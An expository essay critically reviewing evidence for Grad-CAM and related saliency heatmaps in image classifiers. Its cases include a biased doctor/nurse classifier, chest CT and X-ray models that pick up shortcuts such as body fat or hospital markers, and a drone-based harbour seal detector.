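Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each class from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps centred on faces and hair, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

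Selvaraju and colleagues then added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%. In their examples, the new network's maps covered a nurse's short sleeves, and the white coat and stethoscope of a doctor whom the first network had misclassified.

A rule that labeled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 85.5% of the search results, so the bias could go unnoticed there. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, the same rule would be right for only half the images. If the test set was balanced this way, a network that scored 82% on it must also have used other cues.

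The maps suggested where to look for the fault, but they couldn't identify it. A map that highlights the face is consistent with a network that relies on sex, but also with one that relies on age or glasses. The errors and the make-up of the training set pointed to sex specifically, and anyone could have found both without a heatmap, for example by sorting the misclassified people by sex. Selvaraju and colleagues didn't compare searches with and without maps, so the experiment doesn't show that the maps were necessary.

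The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the new maps, because it doesn't depend on Grad-CAM being right. But the paper doesn't give the size of the test set, and if it had 100 images, a gain of eight points could be due to chance. It's also unclear from the paper whether both networks were tested on the same images. A third network, retrained on new images picked without regard to sex, would have shown how much of the gain came just from more varied photographs.

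### Two crowd studies

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to test what people can learn from the pictures. Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain heatmaps of the doctor-nurse example.

In the first study, workers picked the right one of two classes 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. The study covered 90 image-class pairs and collected nine answers per picture from 43 workers. The 44.44% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so it is probably due partly to chance or the choice of images. Guided Grad-CAM's 11-point lead over guessing is therefore a safer estimate of what Grad-CAM added than the 17-point gap between the methods.

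The second study tested whether people could tell which of two networks was better from their visualisations alone. On PASCAL VOC 2007, VGG-16 had a mean average precision (a measure of how well a network ranks the images of each class) of 79.09%, and AlexNet had 69.20%. For images that both networks had classified correctly, 54 workers compared a visualisation from each and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The mean rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

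Workers preferred the more accurate network, but they may have been choosing the sharper pictures. Guided backpropagation received a rating of 1.00, even though Adebayo and colleagues later found that its pictures hardly change when the network's weights are random. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, while VGG-16's moves them one, so AlexNet's pictures are likely to be coarser regardless of what the networks have learned. Comparing two copies of VGG-16, one trained for less time, would have been fairer.

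### Chest CT: lungs, heart and body fat

In medicine, a heatmap that highlights the wrong place can lead a doctor to reject a sound prediction. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) give examples in which Grad-CAM's averaging could do this. They trained a network, AxialNet, to recognise 80 abnormalities using RAD-ChestCT, a set of 36,316 chest CT scans. A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing one slice through the body. AxialNet applies the same convolutions to every slice, turns each slice's feature maps into scores with one fully connected layer, and averages the scores over the slices.

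Averaging over $H$ slices only divides every weight by $H$, so HiResCAM still shows the exact contributions, as it does for other heads with one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over height, width and depth. For three lung findings (groundglass, opacity and aspiration), Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Draelos and Carin suspect that some channels respond to light grey tissue. These findings look light grey, but the heart next to them is lighter, so a single weight for the whole channel would make the heart the brightest part of the map. In three other examples, including honeycombing of the lungs, both maps looked reasonable. The paper doesn't measure how often the two methods highlight different organs.

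HiResCAM also revealed a probable fault in the network, which seemed to rely on body fat to detect atherosclerosis, a build-up of deposits in the arteries. Doctors diagnose the disease near the heart by looking at the large vessels there. For an overweight patient with atherosclerosis, the network's probability was 170% above its average, but the map highlighted fat in the body wall. For a thinner patient with clearly visible deposits, the probability was only 108% above average. Overweight people are more likely to have atherosclerosis, so body fat helps a network to guess, but relying on it fails for patients like the second one.

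Draelos and Carin responded by adding a penalty to the training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{forbidden}} \log(1 - a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the HiResCAM value at position $i$, and the forbidden positions lie outside the organs in which the abnormality occurs. The penalty is zero where the map is dark and grows as $a_i$ approaches 1. A program worked out the allowed organs from the radiologists' written reports and from automatic outlines of the lungs and the area around the heart.

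After retraining, the thinner patient's probability was 157% above average. Across the test set, the share of the highlighted area inside the allowed organs rose from 20.7% to 27.6%. Measured with Grad-CAM, the share rose only from 20.1% to 21.4%, so someone who relied on Grad-CAM would have concluded that the penalty had almost no effect.

The rise in this share is weak evidence that the network stopped using body fat, because the penalty directly rewards such a rise. A network could keep the penalty low while still using the fat. AxialNet builds on ResNet-18, whose receptive field is 435 pixels wide, and the slices are only 420 pixels wide, so a cell over the artery can contain information about the body wall. The thinner patient's higher probability is better evidence, but it is only one case. A proper test would compare accuracy on thin patients who have the disease and overweight patients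 who don't.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes the same objection to training that moves heatmaps onto a lesion. It cites a set of brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside it.

In an earlier study that Draelos and Carin describe, Zech and colleagues examined CAM maps for a network that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays and found metal tokens and processing marks that differed between hospitals. They then checked separately how well the hospital alone predicted pneumonia, and sorting the X-rays this way gave an AUROC of 0.861. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Knowing the hospital was therefore enough for a good score, though this result doesn't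 show how much the network relied on it.

### Chest X-rays: heatmaps against radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and a separate group of three did the same to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best of the seven, but its overlap with the first group's outlines was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's in the 2022 preprint and 24.0% lower in the published version. Its hit rate, the share of cases in which the brightest point lay inside the outline, was 29.4% lower in the preprint.

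The results behind these averages varied widely. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists', while for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it was 56.1% higher. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. A network can also recognise something very well even when its heatmap locates it poorly. For tubes, pacemakers and other support devices, the AUROC was 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

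Saporta and colleagues consider it difficult or even impossible to tell whether the network or the heatmap method causes such misses. But the standard DenseNet-121 meets CAM's condition, so Grad-CAM at its last layer divides the class score exactly among the cells. The misses must then come from the network's choice of evidence, the receptive fields or the coarse grid. Saporta and colleagues mention heatmaps of 14 by 14 cells enlarged to about 2,000 pixels across, which makes each cell about 143 pixels wide, far too coarse for a thin tube.

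Good overlap can be misleading too, because many findings always occur in the same place. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) took the boxes drawn from heatmaps and, without resizing them, shifted them, placed them at random or centred them in the image. On one set of X-rays, CAM and Grad-CAM beat the best of these moved boxes for only two to four of seven findings. On the set that Saporta and colleagues released, they beat the best moved boxes for two of eight findings, while radiologists did so for four to seven. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box scored perfectly under a lenient overlap threshold, because the heart's position hardly varies between patients.

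Qiu also developed a method that multiplies the class map by a map of patches that look unusual compared with other people's X-rays. It improved localisation, measured by overlap under strict thresholds, but it was the least faithful of the three methods tested, as its maps agreed least with the effect of covering parts of the image.

### Can a heatmap warn of a wrong diagnosis?

Hospitals don't usually have outlines to compare with a heatmap, but they need a warning when a particular prediction is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps could give this warning. They used a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, both trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and ran them on new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66%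 of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms.

For each reported finding, they divided the share of the heatmap's brightness inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. A uniform map has a ratio of 1. They tested whether this ratio separates correct findings from false alarms better than the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the AUROC for DenseNet-121. The last column shows the effect of adding the ratio to an error detector that used two measures of confidence and had been fitted at the NIH.

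| X-rays from | Heatmap concentration | Network's confidence | Change from adding the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The heatmaps carried some information in Hanoi, but adding them made the detector worse there. At the NIH, after accounting for confidence, maps more concentrated on the chest had slightly more errors, so the detector linked concentration with error, although in Hanoi it was a sign of fewer errors. A hospital would need its own correctly labelled X-rays to learn which relationship holds there, and even with such labels, Chapagai and colleagues found no reliable gain in catching false alarms.

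The maps still depended on the network. Randomising the classifier's last layer changed them almost completely, with an average rank correlation of 0.030 between old and new maps. But DenseNet-121's map only divides up the class score across the image, so it can't independently check whether that score is right. Evidence for a false alarm also usually comes from the chest. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's reported findings had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map.

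However, the measure is crude, because a map would score well even if a radiologist might notice that it highlights a part of the lung where the condition rarely occurs. On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's map was in the right place 57.5% of the time, while the radiologists were right 88.8% of the time. A doctor who distrusted every misplaced map would therefore reject many correct findings.

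*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result with real readers. Three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors to one), and reading time fell by about 25%. But the radiologists always saw the maps on the second reading, when they already knew the images, so familiarity may have contributed to the improvement. The maps also showed where the network had detected a possible tumour, so its prediction alone might have helped as much. Showing half of the images with the map first, and others with only the prediction, would separate these effects.

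Other studies mainly assess whether the maps look right. Clinicians rated 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, at an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the ratings can't show whether wrong predictions have less plausible maps. Nine of the maps highlighted visible artefacts. This finding is more useful because covering the artefacts and running the network again would show whether the predictions depended on them.

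*Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* takes its Grad-CAM maps as confirmation that the network uses clinically relevant features. Two example images support this, but the average overlap between the maps and experts' outlines was only 0.08. With overlap that low, two good-looking examples are poor evidence that the network used the right features, although the low overlap doesn't prove that it used the wrong ones.

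### Seals and black ice

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou and colleagues used heatmaps on a Faster R-CNN that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay National Park. The network draws a box around each seal, so an image has a separate class score for every detection. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) describes how a Faster R-CNN computes these scores. The convolutional layers compute feature maps for the whole image, and a small network proposes regions that may contain an object. A pooling step then converts the features inside each region to a fixed size, and fully connected layers use them to compute the region's class probabilities and adjust its box.

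For each detection, Zhou and colleagues backpropagated the predicted class's score to the last block of the ResNet-50 that supplies the feature maps. They made heatmaps with HiResCAM and with LayerCAM, which uses only the positive gradients. Both suit this task better than Grad-CAM, whose single weight per channel would also highlight other seals in the photograph, which have their own boxes and scores. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't hold here, though, because several layers follow the pooling.

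The brightest point of the LayerCAM map fell inside a hand-drawn box for 94.7% of 132 seals, compared with 69.7% for HiResCAM. Zhou and colleagues see the maps' agreement with the seals as a sign that the detector uses the animals and not their surroundings. But Faster R-CNN's design makes this agreement likely whatever the detector has learned. Only features from the proposed region reach the fully connected layers, so the gradients, and therefore both maps, should be zero almost everywhere else. Each cell in that region can still contain information about the ice around the seal, because its receptive field extends well beyond the box.

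Zhou and colleagues also hid parts of each seal and measured the detector's confidence. They divided the image into small patches and, among those that overlapped the detection box, repeatedly hid the one that lowered the confidence most, until the confidence fell below 0.5.

| Change to the patches | Average fall in confidence | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filling with a plain background colour | 0.97 | 97.33% |
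| Random noise | 0.87 | 80.00% |
| Blur | 0.27 | 21.33% |

These tests show that the detector needs the pixels in and around the seal. They don't check the heatmaps, because the box and the search determined which patches to change. The heatmaps could have been checked by hiding the brightest patches in each map and comparing the result with that of hiding equally large patches elsewhere in the box.

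In a further test with black patches, the search succeeded in only 40 of 76 images (52.6%). Zhou and colleagues report that black patches removed 100% of detections and conclude that the detector doesn't rely mainly on colour, but the 100% covers only those 40 images. Black may therefore have been a less effective fill than the background colour, perhaps because a black patch on ice still looks like a seal.

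Several of the detector's false alarms were patches of black ice, which makes this explanation plausible. The heatmaps were bright on these patches, but they added little because the detector's own boxes already showed which objects it had mistaken for seals. The heatmaps couldn't show whether colour, shape or the surrounding ice caused the mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues suggest training with more examples of black ice, but they didn't try it. One reason to think it would help is that they removed photographs with no seals on floating ice when they prepared the data, and probably lost many pictures of dark ice without seals. Putting the removed photographs back, retraining and counting the false alarms on new photographs would test the idea without a heatmap.
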